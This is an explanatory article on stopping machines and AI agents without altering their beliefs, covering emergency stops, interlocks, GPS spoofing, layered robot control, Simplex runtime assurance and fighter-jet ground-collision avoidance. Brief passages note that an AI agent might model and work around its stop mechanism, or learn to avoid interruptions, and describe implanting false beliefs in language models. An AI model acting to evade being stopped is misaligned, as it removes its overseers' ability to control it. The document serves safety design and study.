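# Stopping an AI system's actions without changing its beliefs

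## What it means to stop an action and leave beliefs alone

Inhibition blocks an action that a machine has already selected, without changing the evidence, beliefs or goals that led to the selection. Engineers can do this by cutting the power to a motor or refusing to pass on a command. The emergency stop on a factory machine is one example, and another is a permission check that refuses a command from a language-model agent (a program in which a language model operates other software). Engineers can also prevent an action by feeding the machine a false sensor reading or changing its goal, but these methods are not inhibition because they change the basis for the selection.

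Inhibition appeals to designers because it leaves the system's beliefs about the world unchanged. But this appeal is limited, because a system with working sensors can often find out that something stopped it and so gain a new, true belief.

### The loop from observation to action

Here, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes, updates its beliefs, chooses an action and carries it out. Each action affects what the agent observes next. Its beliefs are what it takes to be true or probable about its surroundings, including the effects of its own actions.

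Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, divided an agent that can't fully observe its world into two components. A state estimator computes a new belief from the old belief, the last action and the newest observation. A policy is a rule that chooses an action based on that belief. The belief is a list of probabilities, one for each state the world might be in. A robot lost in an office building might be almost certain that it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor, and still allow some chance of the fifth. The robot needs that uncertainty to decide whether to drive on or stop and look for a landmark, and a single best guess would discard it.

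Bayes' rule determines how much an observation should change a belief. In its simplest form, the odds in favour of a claim after an observation equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the observation's probability if the claim is true to its probability if the claim is false. An observation that is equally likely either way leaves the odds unchanged.

The goal enters as reward, a number the agent receives at each step. An agent that plans ahead cares about the return, the total of the rewards to come, and most models discount it, so that later rewards count for less:

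return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 one step later and 8.1 the step after. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the same sum is also the expected total reward if the run has a chance of 1 − γ of ending at every step. A discounting agent therefore already plans like one that might be cut off at any moment. But that chance is the same whatever the agent does, so it gives the agent no reason to dodge a stop. Stops that depend on what the agent does can give it one.

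A stop can act at five places in this loop. Someone can forge or withhold the observations, overwrite a belief directly, or change the reward. An operator can temporarily replace the policy with a fixed safe one, which amounts to an interruption. An action gate between choice and execution can let each action through or block it.

### A robot at a bridge

Suppose a delivery robot assigns a probability of 0.9 to a bridge being sound. Crossing is worth 10 if the bridge is sound and −50 if it is not, and waiting is worth 0. The expected value of crossing is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the robot would cross. But a crowd has gathered on the far bank, and the operator wants the robot to wait for that reason, which is unrelated to the bridge.

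The operator could forge a sensor reading that an unsound bridge would produce three times as often as a sound one. By Bayes' rule, the reading lowers the robot's odds that the bridge is sound from 9:1 to 3:1, a probability of 0.75. The value of crossing falls to 7.5 − 12.5 = −5, so the robot stops. But the robot uses the same belief for other decisions. Suppose it can call out a repair crew at a cost of 4, and an early repair saves 20 if the bridge is unsound. At the original 0.1 probability that the bridge is unsound, the expected saving is only 2, so the call isn't worth making. At 0.25 the expected saving is 5, so the forged reading leads the robot to call the crew. Any other robot that relies on its map will also overestimate the chance that the bridge is unsound.

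People probably do stop real machines this way. *Above Us Only Stars* (2019), a report by the security-data nonprofit C4ADS, traced false satellite-navigation signals in Russia, Crimea and Syria. In Russia and Crimea, the signals made receivers report that they were at a civilian airport, often dozens of kilometres from their true position. Many commercial drones have a firmware lock that keeps them out of the airspace over airports, and a drone that accepts the false position will land at once or fly toward what it calculates to be permitted airspace. C4ADS judged that the signals were meant to trigger this lock, a plausible inference from the choice of airports and from the timing, since many of the episodes coincided with visits by the Russian president.

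The drone's motors and flight rules stay as the manufacturer left them. Only its evidence changes, and everyone else in range receives the same evidence. C4ADS counted 9,883 instances between February 2016 and November 2018 in which a ship's navigation system placed it at an airport, affecting 1,311 commercial vessels. Russian-flagged ships were among the worst hit. In central Moscow, Uber's app calculated fares for places thousands of miles away, and a fitness app showed people exercising on an airport runway. This is the repair-crew problem on a larger scale, because a forged reading affects everyone who uses it.

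Overwriting the belief avoids the broadcast, and in the delivery robot it would mean changing one number. A language model has no such number. In work from the fellows programme at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, training a model on synthetic documents that assert a false fact often, but not always, implanted what the researchers considered a genuine belief. Telling the model the false fact in a prompt or editing its internals did not. An implanted belief may also affect beliefs it was not meant to change. The LessWrong forum post *what happens when you train models on false facts* reports experiments on two small models. The one with 3 billion parameters shifted related beliefs in the expected direction, but also changed control beliefs that should have stayed the same. The one with 8 billion kept the controls steadier but did not always update the related beliefs, which leaves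 a model holding claims that fit together badly. Two small models are limited evidence, but neither allowed the clean, single edit that a stop would need.

Changing the robot's goal leaves its beliefs alone. A penalty of 5 on crossing lowers the value of crossing from 4 to −1, so the robot waits, though it still assigns a probability of 0.9 to the bridge being sound. Any penalty above 4 would work as long as nothing else changes. But if the parcel is worth 15 instead of 10, crossing is worth 13.5 − 5 = 8.5 before the penalty and 3.5 after it, and the robot drives into the crowd. It would also cross with the original parcel if a new inspection convinced it that the bridge was certainly sound. Because the penalty is only one term in a sum, the operator has to guess in advance how large the other terms will get.

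Blocking the robot's wheels stops it regardless of the parcel's value and leaves its belief at 0.9. This avoids calling out a repair crew needlessly, and it has two other advantages for designers. First, it makes the fault easier to diagnose. The robot's log shows that it chose to cross at a belief of 0.9 and a value of 4, so an engineer can see that it takes no account of crowds. If the robot had been deceived instead, its log would show a reasonable decision to avoid a doubtful bridge, which would hide the fault that made the stop necessary. Second, it makes resuming simpler. When the crowd leaves, the operator releases the wheels and the robot carries on with an accurate map. After forging a reading, the operator has to withdraw it and also track down whatever followed from it.

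The block also has a drawback. It leaves all the robot's reasons for crossing in place, so the robot will choose to cross again at each later step, and the gate has to work every time. If there is a ford downstream, the robot may try to cross there instead.

### What a blocked robot can find out

The robot chose to cross, but its camera still shows the near bank. The image is accurate, but what the robot should conclude from it depends on what it knows about the gate. If the designer doesn't tell it about the gate, the robot may form false beliefs even though nobody has edited its beliefs directly.

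The state estimator in Kaelbling and colleagues updates a robot's beliefs using its last action as well as its last observation. In one example, a robot is in a row of four squares with a goal in the third. The other three squares look identical, and the robot starts out equally likely to be in any of them. It can move east or west. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and the robot stays where it is if a move would take it off the row. After it moves east once and doesn't see the goal, its probabilities for the first, second and fourth squares are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45. After a second such move they are 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736, so the robot has good reason to think it is at the eastern end.

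Now suppose (this part is not in the paper) that a gate held the wheels both times and the estimator received no signal of this. The robot has not moved, and two more observations of the same square have added no information, so the correct probabilities are still one third each. But the estimator has recorded two moves east, so it assigns a probability of 0.736 to the last square. The goal is west of that square, so the robot will turn west, even though the goal is east of two of the three squares where it might be.

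The obvious fix is to give the estimator the action that the wheels carried out, which was to stay, but there are two ways to record that action. *Generalized Thompson Sampling for Sequential Decision-Making and Causal Inference* (2013) explains that when an agent learns by Bayes' rule, observations change its beliefs about the environment but its own actions do not, because the agent chose them itself. If "stay" is recorded as the robot's own choice, the robot learns nothing about the world from it. If the record is "chose to cross, gate refused", the refusal is an observation, and the robot can reason about why somebody refused.

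Suppose that, in the robot's experience, operators block a crossing three times as often when the bridge is unsound as when it is sound. The operator's refusal then lowers the robot's belief that the bridge is sound from 0.9 to 0.75, the same drop the forged reading caused. The evidence is real and the inference is correct, but the robot is still misled, because the operator was worried about a crowd. A message giving that reason would bring the belief back to 0.9. So a system's beliefs can change even when nobody edits them, and telling the system more about the stop may keep them more accurate than telling it less.

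If the robot isn't told why it was stopped, it can only use the explanations it already has. Kaelbling and colleagues open their paper with a robot that sometimes "stays where it is" when it means to move, because its actions are unreliable. A robot built on that assumption would attribute a blocked crossing to its wheels. If it also learns how reliable its wheels are, it would lower its estimate of their reliability on every other road. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) states the general limit that a belief state summarises only what the agent can infer from its past actions and observations, so it omits anything missing from that history.

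Leaving a system's beliefs unedited is therefore different from keeping it ignorant of the stop. A block at the wheels leaves beliefs unedited by construction, but it does nothing to hide the stop. Hiding it would take a fake camera feed of the far bank and a false count of wheel turns, which is a more elaborate version of the forged reading. Deleting the episode afterwards is not a safe alternative either. Orseau and Armstrong warn in *Safely Interruptible Agents* that removing interrupted stretches from a learner's training data is likely to introduce a bias of its own.

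Orseau and Armstrong's paper on agents that learn from reward separates the aims in a similar way. They ask how to ensure that a robot does not learn about human interruptions, "or at least acts under the assumption" that none will ever happen again. Their formal definition follows the second, weaker wording. The agent's history may include an interruption, provided that the agent eventually behaves as though no more were coming. To achieve this, they leave the observations alone and temporarily impose a different policy on the agent, so that its history records the interruption as something it did. Standard models treat a robot's motors as part of the world, so a learner may mistake a gate at the wheels for a fact about the bridge. Orseau and Armstrong count the interruption as part of the agent to prevent this.

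The same three questions therefore apply to mechanisms as different as a red button on a lathe and a filter on a chatbot. The first is what the mechanism blocks, which may be a single movement, a class of commands, or the whole system. The second is what the system receives afterwards, which may be a plain refusal, a refusal with reasons, a record that presents a substitute action as the system's own, or nothing. The third is what the system learns or assumes because of the stop. Designers decide the first two, but the third also depends on how the system learns. If a designer hasn't considered this, a robot that is stopped may come to treat its wheels as unreliable.

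## Emergency stops and interlocks on machines

When a safety circuit stops a factory robot arm, it cuts power to the motors but leaves the controller, the computer that selected the movement, running, much as with the delivery robot whose wheels were blocked. ABB, which makes industrial robots, defines a safety stop as one that disconnects only the motor power, so operators only need to restore that power to recover. The controller keeps the program and its place in it. The encoders, which measure how far each joint has turned, can keep reporting the arm's position.

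### What loses power

IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three categories of stop. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes how they apply to a robot arm.

| Category | Power to the motors | How the arm stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut immediately | Brakes and friction stop it, with no help from the motors |
| 1 | Cut once the arm is still | The motors slow it down under control |
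| 2 | Left on | The motors slow it down and can then hold it in place |

The categories concern only the power that produces motion. The controller, the encoders and the stored program can stay on in all three.

The stop category affects where the arm ends up. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, each joint brakes as fast as it can in a category 0 stop, so the arm may leave its programmed path. In a category 1 stop, it stays on the path until it stops. On the controller described in ABB's *Product manual*, the motors stop the arm and the drive units cut the power after about 1 second. A machine without good brakes may keep moving for some time after a category 0 stop. Schneider Electric, which makes motor drives, warns people to stay out of the area while a machine coasts down.

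OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, explains in *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety* that a Category 2 stop causes less wear and allows a quicker restart. But the motors still have power, so the safety system has to monitor the stationary arm and trigger an immediate stop if it moves.

A motor drive, the electronic unit that supplies power to a motor, can also remove that power without opening a switch. In safe torque off, the drive blocks the pulses of current that make the motor turn, so the motor can no longer produce a turning force, but the drive's electronics stay on. Engineers commonly use this for category 0 stops. Safe stop 1 slows the motor before applying safe torque off, which gives a category 1 stop. Safe stop 2 slows the motor and then monitors it with the power still on. Safe torque off does not hold up a load, so a machine's outstretched arm also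 needs mechanical brakes.

### Emergency stops and protective stops

A person starts an emergency stop, usually by pressing a red button. *Safety of machinery* (International Organization for Standardization, 2015) sets the design rules. A single human action must be enough to trigger the stop, which must override all the machine's other functions and stay in force until someone resets it by hand. The reset must not start the machine. People must also be able to press the button without first having to think through the consequences.

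Even this stop can't cut power to everything. It must not interfere with fire suppression or freeing a trapped person. ISO notes that some auxiliary equipment, such as brakes and magnetic chucks, may have to keep running. A magnetic chuck that needs current to hold a workpiece would release it while it was still spinning if the button cut the chuck's power.

A protective stop usually starts automatically, when a device such as a door switch detects a person and signals the controller. The OPC Foundation, which publishes data standards for industrial equipment, quotes ISO's definition of a protective stop as an interruption that "retains the programme logic to facilitate a restart". Doosan Robotics' *Safety-Rated Stop Function* describes a robot whose emergency stop can use safe torque off or safe stop 1. Its protective stop can also use safe stop 2, which leaves the motors powered.

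The current standard for industrial robots, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), lists a normal stop alongside these two. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, an article by a member of ISO's robotics committee, gives the end of a shift as a typical use. The robot has to stop safely, for instance without dropping its load. The committee hoped that including a normal stop would reduce misuse of the emergency button.

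IBF Solutions reports that, by default, a robot installation's emergency stop needs performance level c, which allows up to three dangerous failures per million hours, while its protective stop needs the stricter level d, which allows less than one. ISO treats the emergency stop as an addition to other safeguards and forbids designers to use it as a substitute for them. The protective stop has to work every time someone enters the robot's area, whether or not anyone has noticed the danger. Manufacturers can exceed the defaults, and Doosan rates its emergency stop at level e, which is stricter than d.

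### From a broken light beam to a restart

Suppose a robot arm is carrying a casting from a conveyor to a drilling fixture. A fence surrounds the arm, and a row of light beams, called a light curtain, covers the only opening. The arm is halfway through its move, at line 40 of its program, when a worker reaches through the opening.

The worker's arm breaks a beam, and the light curtain switches off the signal it normally sends to the controller's safety input. ABB intends these inputs for cell doors, light curtains and light beams. The controller makes a category 1 stop, so the motors slow the robot arm along its path and then lose power. Mechanical brakes hold the joints, and the gripper still holds the casting. The controller keeps its place at line 40 of the program, and the encoders still measure each joint's angle.

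When the worker steps back, the beam is no longer blocked, but the arm stays where it is. In a cell with a manual reset, someone has to check that the cell is empty and press a reset button, preferably from a place where they can see inside but can't reach the arm. The reset only clears the stop. The arm moves again when someone gives a separate start command, and the program continues from line 40.

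OSHA describes an accident that shows why clearing a sensor's light beam should not restart a robot arm. A service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once it was clean, the sensor signalled that the robot could resume, and the robot struck him. The reading was accurate because nothing was blocking the beam, but the control system treated a clear beam as proof that nobody was in danger. A manual reset adds a human check before the robot restarts. OSHA does allow some robots to resume automatically after a category 2 stop if sensors keep monitoring the space and establish that nobody is in it.

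When a protective device trips, the safety circuit blocks all movement by the arm's motors, and the controller receives a signal that this has happened. The stop gives the controller no other information, and its program still relies on the rest of the cell being as it was at line 40.

The delivery robot counted moves that its wheels had never made, but the arm's encoders measure where its joints are, so the controller doesn't need to assume that a command succeeded. However, the encoders measure only the joints. If the worker pushed the drilling fixture 20 millimetres to one side, the program still contains the old coordinates, and the arm will drive the casting into the fixture's edge.

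The arm may also have sagged during the stop. If the shoulder brake slips by half a degree and the casting is 1.5 metres from the shoulder, the casting drops by about 13 millimetres. The shoulder encoder registers the slip, so the controller can correct for it, but it still has to bring the arm back to its path, perhaps past something the worker left in the cell. If the casting slips inside the gripper instead, the encoders don't detect it because no joint turns. The retained model is therefore accurate only where the cell hasn't changed since the stop. Before restarting, someone has to inspect whatever the sensors don't cover, or the program has to measure it again.

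### Three safety circuits and what they assume

With fail-safe wiring, a fault in the stop circuit stops the machine, just as pressing the stop button does. In a simple emergency-stop circuit, current flows through the button's closed contacts to an electromagnet, which holds the motor's power switch shut against a spring. Pressing the button breaks the current, and the spring opens the switch. A cut wire, a loose terminal or a failed power supply has the same effect. If the button had to send a current to stop the motor, a cut wire could go unnoticed until someone needed the button. The power switch's contacts can still weld together, so designers often put two switches in series. The design is suitable only if the motor is safe without power.

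An interlock prevents an action unless a stated condition holds. A switch on the door of the robot's cell can be part of the same kind of circuit, so opening the door cuts the current and stops the arm. The designer assumes that a closed door means an empty cell, and that the arm will stop before anyone who opens the door can reach it. The first assumption fails if a worker walks in and a colleague shuts the door, which is another reason for a manual reset. It also fails if there is another way in. In one OSHA case, the back of a moving robot pinned a worker against a post. One possible cause OSHA lists is a gap in the fence that let the worker in without triggering a stop.

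A dead-man's control lets a machine move only while a person keeps hold of it. A worker who programs a robot from inside its fence carries a control unit with a three-position switch, which lets current through only while held in its middle position. Releasing the switch or squeezing it hard stops the robot, because a worker might drop the unit or clench their fist in fright. While the worker is inside, the robot may move no faster than 250 millimetres per second, slowly enough for them to step away. The design assumes that stopping is the best response to whatever has happened to the worker, which may be false if the arm has already pinned them against something. This is one reason why people need a way to move the robot without its motors.

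People also get around these safeguards. OSHA lists time pressure as a source of accidents because employers, and sometimes workers, push to resume production, and people in a hurry overlook safety functions or skip shutdown steps. Workers also have to do some jobs inside the fence. OSHA cites Swedish and Japanese studies in which many robot accidents happened during installation, programming, testing and maintenance rather than normal operation. Studies of this kind don't measure how often workers bypass safeguards.

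A badly placed light curtain can stop a machine needlessly, and the lost production gives people a reason to bypass it. Changes to a modern robot's speed and reach limits can also be hard to see, because those limits may be software settings. OSHA recommends comparing checksums, short codes calculated from the settings, to check whether anyone has altered them since the last inspection.

### Where cutting the power is dangerous

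All three circuits leave the motors without power. Whether that is safe depends on the machine. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) distinguishes four paradigms of stopping: a simple stop, such as an escalator's; a sequenced shutdown, such as a chemical plant's; a networked stop, such as a railway's; and a distributed stop, which AI agents need.

Anyone can cut the power to an escalator, and doing so is generally safe, though a sudden halt can throw riders forward. For ordinary stops, Washington's escalators had a "glide stop" that brought the steps to rest within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres). The emergency stop acts at once, which is worth the risk of a fall when someone's clothing is caught.

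Getting people to press the emergency stop button may be the harder problem. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the machine, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. The button had been there both times, but one case can't show that the campaign caused the faster response.

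A chemical plant holds hot, pressurised or reacting material. Simply cutting the power can cause a runaway reaction or a toxic release, so operators and automatic systems have to shut the plant down in a set order. Fail-safe design still works, but engineers have to choose a safe position for each part. When the power fails, one spring might close a fuel valve and another might open a cooling valve. Perez notes that the industry commonly designs plants so that a loss of power triggers the shutdown, though the standard doesn't require it.

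On a railway, a stopped train can endanger the train behind it, which may not be able to brake in time. In 1898 the Metropolitan Railway's rules required the rear guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and place small explosive charges on the rail. A driver who ran over one had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If no further signal followed, the driver had to treat its absence as a danger signal, just as a loss of current stops a machine with fail-safe wiring.

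Train crews later got a quicker method. The signalling system detects trains by passing a current through the rails, and a crew can clip a wire across the rails so that the system registers the section as occupied and turns the signals protecting it to danger. Like the forged reading at the bridge, this changes the system's evidence rather than blocking an action. But it does much less harm, because there is a real obstruction and the system uses the reading to keep trains apart.

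On current trains, the passenger alarm applies the brakes only if the train is at a platform. Between stations it alerts the driver, who can continue to a place where people can get off safely. In 2013 smoke filled a carriage on the London Underground at Holland Park. Passengers pulled the alarm and it worked as designed, but nobody told them that it had. They saw no response and couldn't open the doors, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track.

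In July 2013, a parked freight train rolled downhill and derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people and destroying the town centre. Its engineer had left it on a slope with too few hand brakes to hold it alone, so it also relied on air brakes supplied by a running locomotive. When that locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed, and the air pressure leaked away. Shutting down the locomotive was a reasonable response to a fire, but the train's safe state depended on keeping it running. Canadian and US regulators responded with rules on how crews must secure a train after it has stopped.

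### What changes with an AI agent

An AI system, like a machine, can have a stop that doesn't depend on its cooperation. The light curtain stops the robot's motors whatever line its program has reached. Perez points out that a language model's choices are similarly separate from its actions. A model that tries to send an email only produces a request, which a separate, conventional program has to carry out. An operator can therefore stop the email by revoking that program's password or cutting its connection, whatever the model writes next.

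A stop that runs on software can lose its independence if an attacker, or the agent it is supposed to stop, can access that software. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that attackers had built to reprogram the safety controllers. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

Requiring a deliberate reset also makes sense for AI agents, but it is harder to check the scene first. A supervisor can look into a robot cell before pressing the reset button, whereas a stopped AI agent may have left scheduled tasks and sent instructions that other systems are still carrying out. Perez argues that a clean stop has to close each of these in turn. Perez calls the stop distributed because control may also be split between the developer, the company using the agent and the cloud provider, so that each can stop only part of the activity.

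Unlike these machines, an AI system may come to avoid being stopped. Perez writes that a train resists stopping only through momentum, whereas a capable agent can model the mechanism meant to halt it and work around it. Even without such planning, a learning system could become harder to stop if its training rewards behaviour that leads to fewer interruptions. The arm with the light curtain doesn't learn from interruptions, so after a thousand stops it will run line 40 exactly as it did before the first.

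## Robots that block or switch a controller's output

An emergency stop acts on every motor at once. Designers can also write a robot's control software so that it blocks a single message between two parts of the program, or switches the motors to a different controller while the first one keeps running. Switching controllers also suits machines that aren't safe without power, such as an aircraft in flight.

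### Inhibition and suppression in a layered robot

*A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (Rodney Brooks, 1986) describes a wheeled robot at MIT with sonar sensors and a layered control program. Layer zero kept the robot from touching anything, layer one made it wander, and layer two sent it towards distant places. Brooks debugged layer zero and then never altered it. A higher layer could read a lower layer's data and interfere with its messages, but the lower layer kept running without any signal that this was happening.

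Each layer consisted of small modules that sent messages to each other along "wires". A module's input held only the latest message. Messages often went missing and the sender got no acknowledgement, so a module could not determine whether its command had taken effect.

Brooks gave the layers two ways to interfere with each other, inhibition and suppression. In inhibition, a signal on the inhibiting wire blocks a module's output for a fixed time, and any message the module sends during that time is lost. In suppression, a signal blocks the usual messages to a module's input for a fixed time and replaces them with its own.

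Suppose the robot is wandering north when a person steps in front of it. One module treats each obstacle as a force pushing the robot away and adds the forces together. The Runaway module, in layer zero, turns the total force into a command to retreat. The Avoid module, in layer one, combines the same total force with the northward heading and produces a command to turn, say, 40 degrees left. Both commands go to the Turn module, which steers the robot. Avoid's command suppresses Runaway's at Turn's input, so the robot goes around the person.

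Runaway still receives the correct force and sends its command to retreat. But Turn receives "40 degrees left" instead, with nothing to show that this replaced another command.

When the robot has been idle for a few seconds, a layer-two module called Whenlook inhibits wandering so that the robot stays in place while it looks for an open corridor. The Wander module still produces a new heading every ten seconds or so, but Avoid doesn't receive it. Avoid acts only when it has both a heading and a force, so it sends nothing, and its suppression of Runaway soon expires. If the person walks up now, Runaway's command reaches Turn, and the robot still moves away to prevent a collision.

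Suppression can also change a module's evidence. A suppressing wire that ended at Avoid's force input could feed the module a false signal of an obstacle. Suppression can therefore change beliefs when it replaces a sensor reading, but not when it replaces a command.

The modules don't learn from blocked commands, and Runaway reacts only to the current force, so blocking it creates no false belief. Layer two is more vulnerable because it must track a route. Its Pathplan module uses the motion measured by the wheel encoders instead of the commands it sent, so if Runaway pushes the robot off course, the measurements include the detour. The delivery robot's estimator went wrong because it lacked this information. However, the encoders don't detect wheel slip, so Pathplan can still get the robot's position wrong.

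Because suppression expires, layer zero regains control if layer one crashes and stops sending messages. But if Avoid keeps sending bad commands, it also keeps Runaway blocked. The remaining protection is a module that halts forward motion when something is directly ahead. Brooks reported no collisions in several hours of operation, though he noted that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow.

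### The Simplex architecture

Brooks's design lets the newer, more complex layer override the simpler one. The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture, which reverses that priority. A high-performance but not fully verified controller normally runs the machine. A monitor checks its commands and switches to a simple, verified controller when the machine is about to reach a state from which the simple one might not recover it. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) traces the idea to engineers' need to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while it was running.

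Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but can't prove the same of a fast one. They can let the fast program rearrange the items, without letting it add, delete or change any, and then check that the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

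A controller's command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether the command is right. Sha's monitor therefore rejects any command that might lead to instability and accepts all others without confirming that they are right.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex normal controller and a secondary one based on control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in use for over 25 years. The aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary controller can stabilise while the normal controller is flying it.

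The safe controller's recoverable region is the set of states from which it can keep the machine within its limits from then on. As *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) points out, this set has to allow for inertia. If a car is heading for a wall at motorway speed and is one metre away, it hasn't crashed yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

Engineers often describe the region with a formula:

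x′Px ≤ 1

Here x is the list of numbers that describes the machine's state, x′ is the same list written as a row, and P is a table of weights. When x has two numbers, the formula describes an ellipse. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) explains how designers find P. They approximate the machine with linear equations and give the equations and the safety limits to an optimisation program. The program returns the settings of the safe controller and a P for which every state in the ellipse is recoverable. Designers have used the method for systems as complicated as an automated F-16 landing.

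Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018), in *RSimplex*, compute a P for a simplified aircraft whose state consists of its angle of attack, a, and its pitch rate, q. With their numbers the condition is

0.1416a² + 0.1318aq + 0.0807q² ≤ 1

If a and q are both 2 in the model's units, the left side is 1.42, so the state is outside the ellipse. If a is 2 and q is −2, the left side is 0.36, so the state is well inside. The angle is the same in both cases, but the nose is rising in the first, which increases the angle, and falling in the second, which reduces it. Wang and colleagues switch controllers at the edge of a slightly smaller ellipse, and only if the state is moving outwards.

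### A cart approaching a wall

Braking in a straight line shows why the monitor needs a margin. Suppose a cart is heading for a wall and the safe controller brakes at 2 m/s². From speed v, the cart needs v²/4 metres to stop, so at 4 m/s it is recoverable if it has at least 4 metres of room.

But the monitor checks only every half second, and the fast controller might accelerate at up to 1 m/s² between checks. Starting from 4 m/s, the cart could travel 2.125 metres and reach 4.5 m/s before the next check. It would then need 5.06 metres to stop, so the monitor should switch if the wall is less than 7.19 metres away. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues also make finding the recoverable region a key step in setting the switching condition.

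Suppose the fast controller holds the cart at 4 m/s, but accelerates whenever it gets control back after braking.

| Time (s) | Distance to wall (m) | Speed (m/s) | Distance needed (m) | Controller for the next half second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 7.19 | Fast |
| 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 7.19 | Fast |
| 1.0 | 6 | 4 | 7.19 | Safe |
| 1.5 | 4.25 | 3 | 4.69 | Safe |
| 2.0 | 3 | 2 | 2.69 | Fast |
| 2.5 | 1.88 | 2.5 | 3.63 | Safe |

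Without the margin, the monitor would have let the fast controller continue at 1.0 and 1.5 seconds, because the cart still had the 4 metres it needed to stop. At 2.0 seconds the wall would have been only 2 metres away, and the cart would have hit it at about 2.8 m/s even with the brakes on.

With the margin, the cart never hits the wall, but it brakes, accelerates and brakes again. Engineers call this rapid switching chattering, and it wears out machinery. The usual remedy is to make the condition for switching back to the fast controller stricter than the condition for staying with it. If the monitor required twice the distance in the table before switching back, the cart would brake until it stopped, 2 metres from the wall. The fast controller would then set off towards the wall again, just as the delivery robot would keep trying to cross the bridge.

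### Keeping both controllers informed

Both controllers normally keep receiving the same sensor data, whichever one has control. The safe controller has to act on the machine's actual position and speed as soon as it takes over. The fast controller needs current data so that, when it regains control, it doesn't act on where the machine was several seconds earlier.

Even with current sensor data, a controller can command too much acceleration after being blocked. Many controllers add up past errors to correct for steady disturbances such as a headwind. Suppose the fast controller's target speed is 4 m/s and the safe controller holds the cart still for 10 seconds. The sensors correctly report a speed of zero, and the accumulated error reaches 4 × 10 = 40. If the fast controller adds 0.05 m/s² of acceleration for each unit of error, it commands an extra 2 m/s², twice what the cart's motors can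 deliver. When the fast controller regains control, the cart sets off at full power and probably overshoots its target speed.

Control engineers call this build-up "wind-up". It resembles the blocked delivery robot's mistake, because the controller has treated somebody else's stop as a disturbance to overcome. Engineers can prevent it by also sending the controller the command that reached the motors, so that it stops adding up errors it could not correct.

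Some designs avoid the problem by not returning control to the original controller. The procedure Wang and colleagues describe ends when the safe controller takes over. By contrast, the monitor in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) hands control back once the system is safe and stable.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The unverified controller can also be a person. One of Sha's examples is a patient who can press a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient's decisions, so the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses the button. Fighter aircraft have a system that treats the pilot in a similar way.

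The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, prevents pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow in an automatic pull-up and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. It takes over when waiting any longer would bring the path within a set height of the ground. According to Defence Blog, the system runs in the background without any action from the pilot, who can override it.

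Choosing the buffer is difficult because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the F-16 had six warning systems before Auto GCAS, and its accident rate per flight hour hadn't changed. An unconscious pilot couldn't respond to a warning. The systems also often sounded too early, so pilots ignored them or switched them off, just as factory workers bypass a light curtain that keeps stopping the machine. The Auto GCAS team concluded that its system had to be "nuisance free".

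*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. The ranking makes sense if pilots can disable the system, because nuisance warnings might lead them to turn it off and lose its protection. Avoiding nuisances also requires the system to act late. In the cart example, a driver who meant to brake 5 metres from the wall would find a takeover at 7 metres a nuisance. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that engineers adjusted the predicted paths, the recoveries and the altitude buffers to protect pilots in more situations while reducing nuisances.

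Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, describes a student pilot who lost consciousness under high acceleration and was less than four seconds from a fatal crash. His F-16 rolled upright, pulled into a 5-g climb and levelled off. The instructor saw the recovery but at first couldn't tell whether the student or the jet's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) had flown it. An override can look like the controller's own action, so observers need a separate record to tell them apart.

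The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to ground collisions and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of them. The saves are stronger evidence than the estimate, particularly where the pilot was unconscious and couldn't have recovered the aircraft.

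### Learned controllers

Runtime assurance means checking a system while it runs and taking over when necessary. It suits neural networks because engineers can rarely prove in advance how one will behave in every situation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) sets out a research agenda in which a learned controller proposes actions but can affect the physical system only while the runtime check permits it. Engineers accept lower performance from the safe controller that takes over so that they can analyse it.

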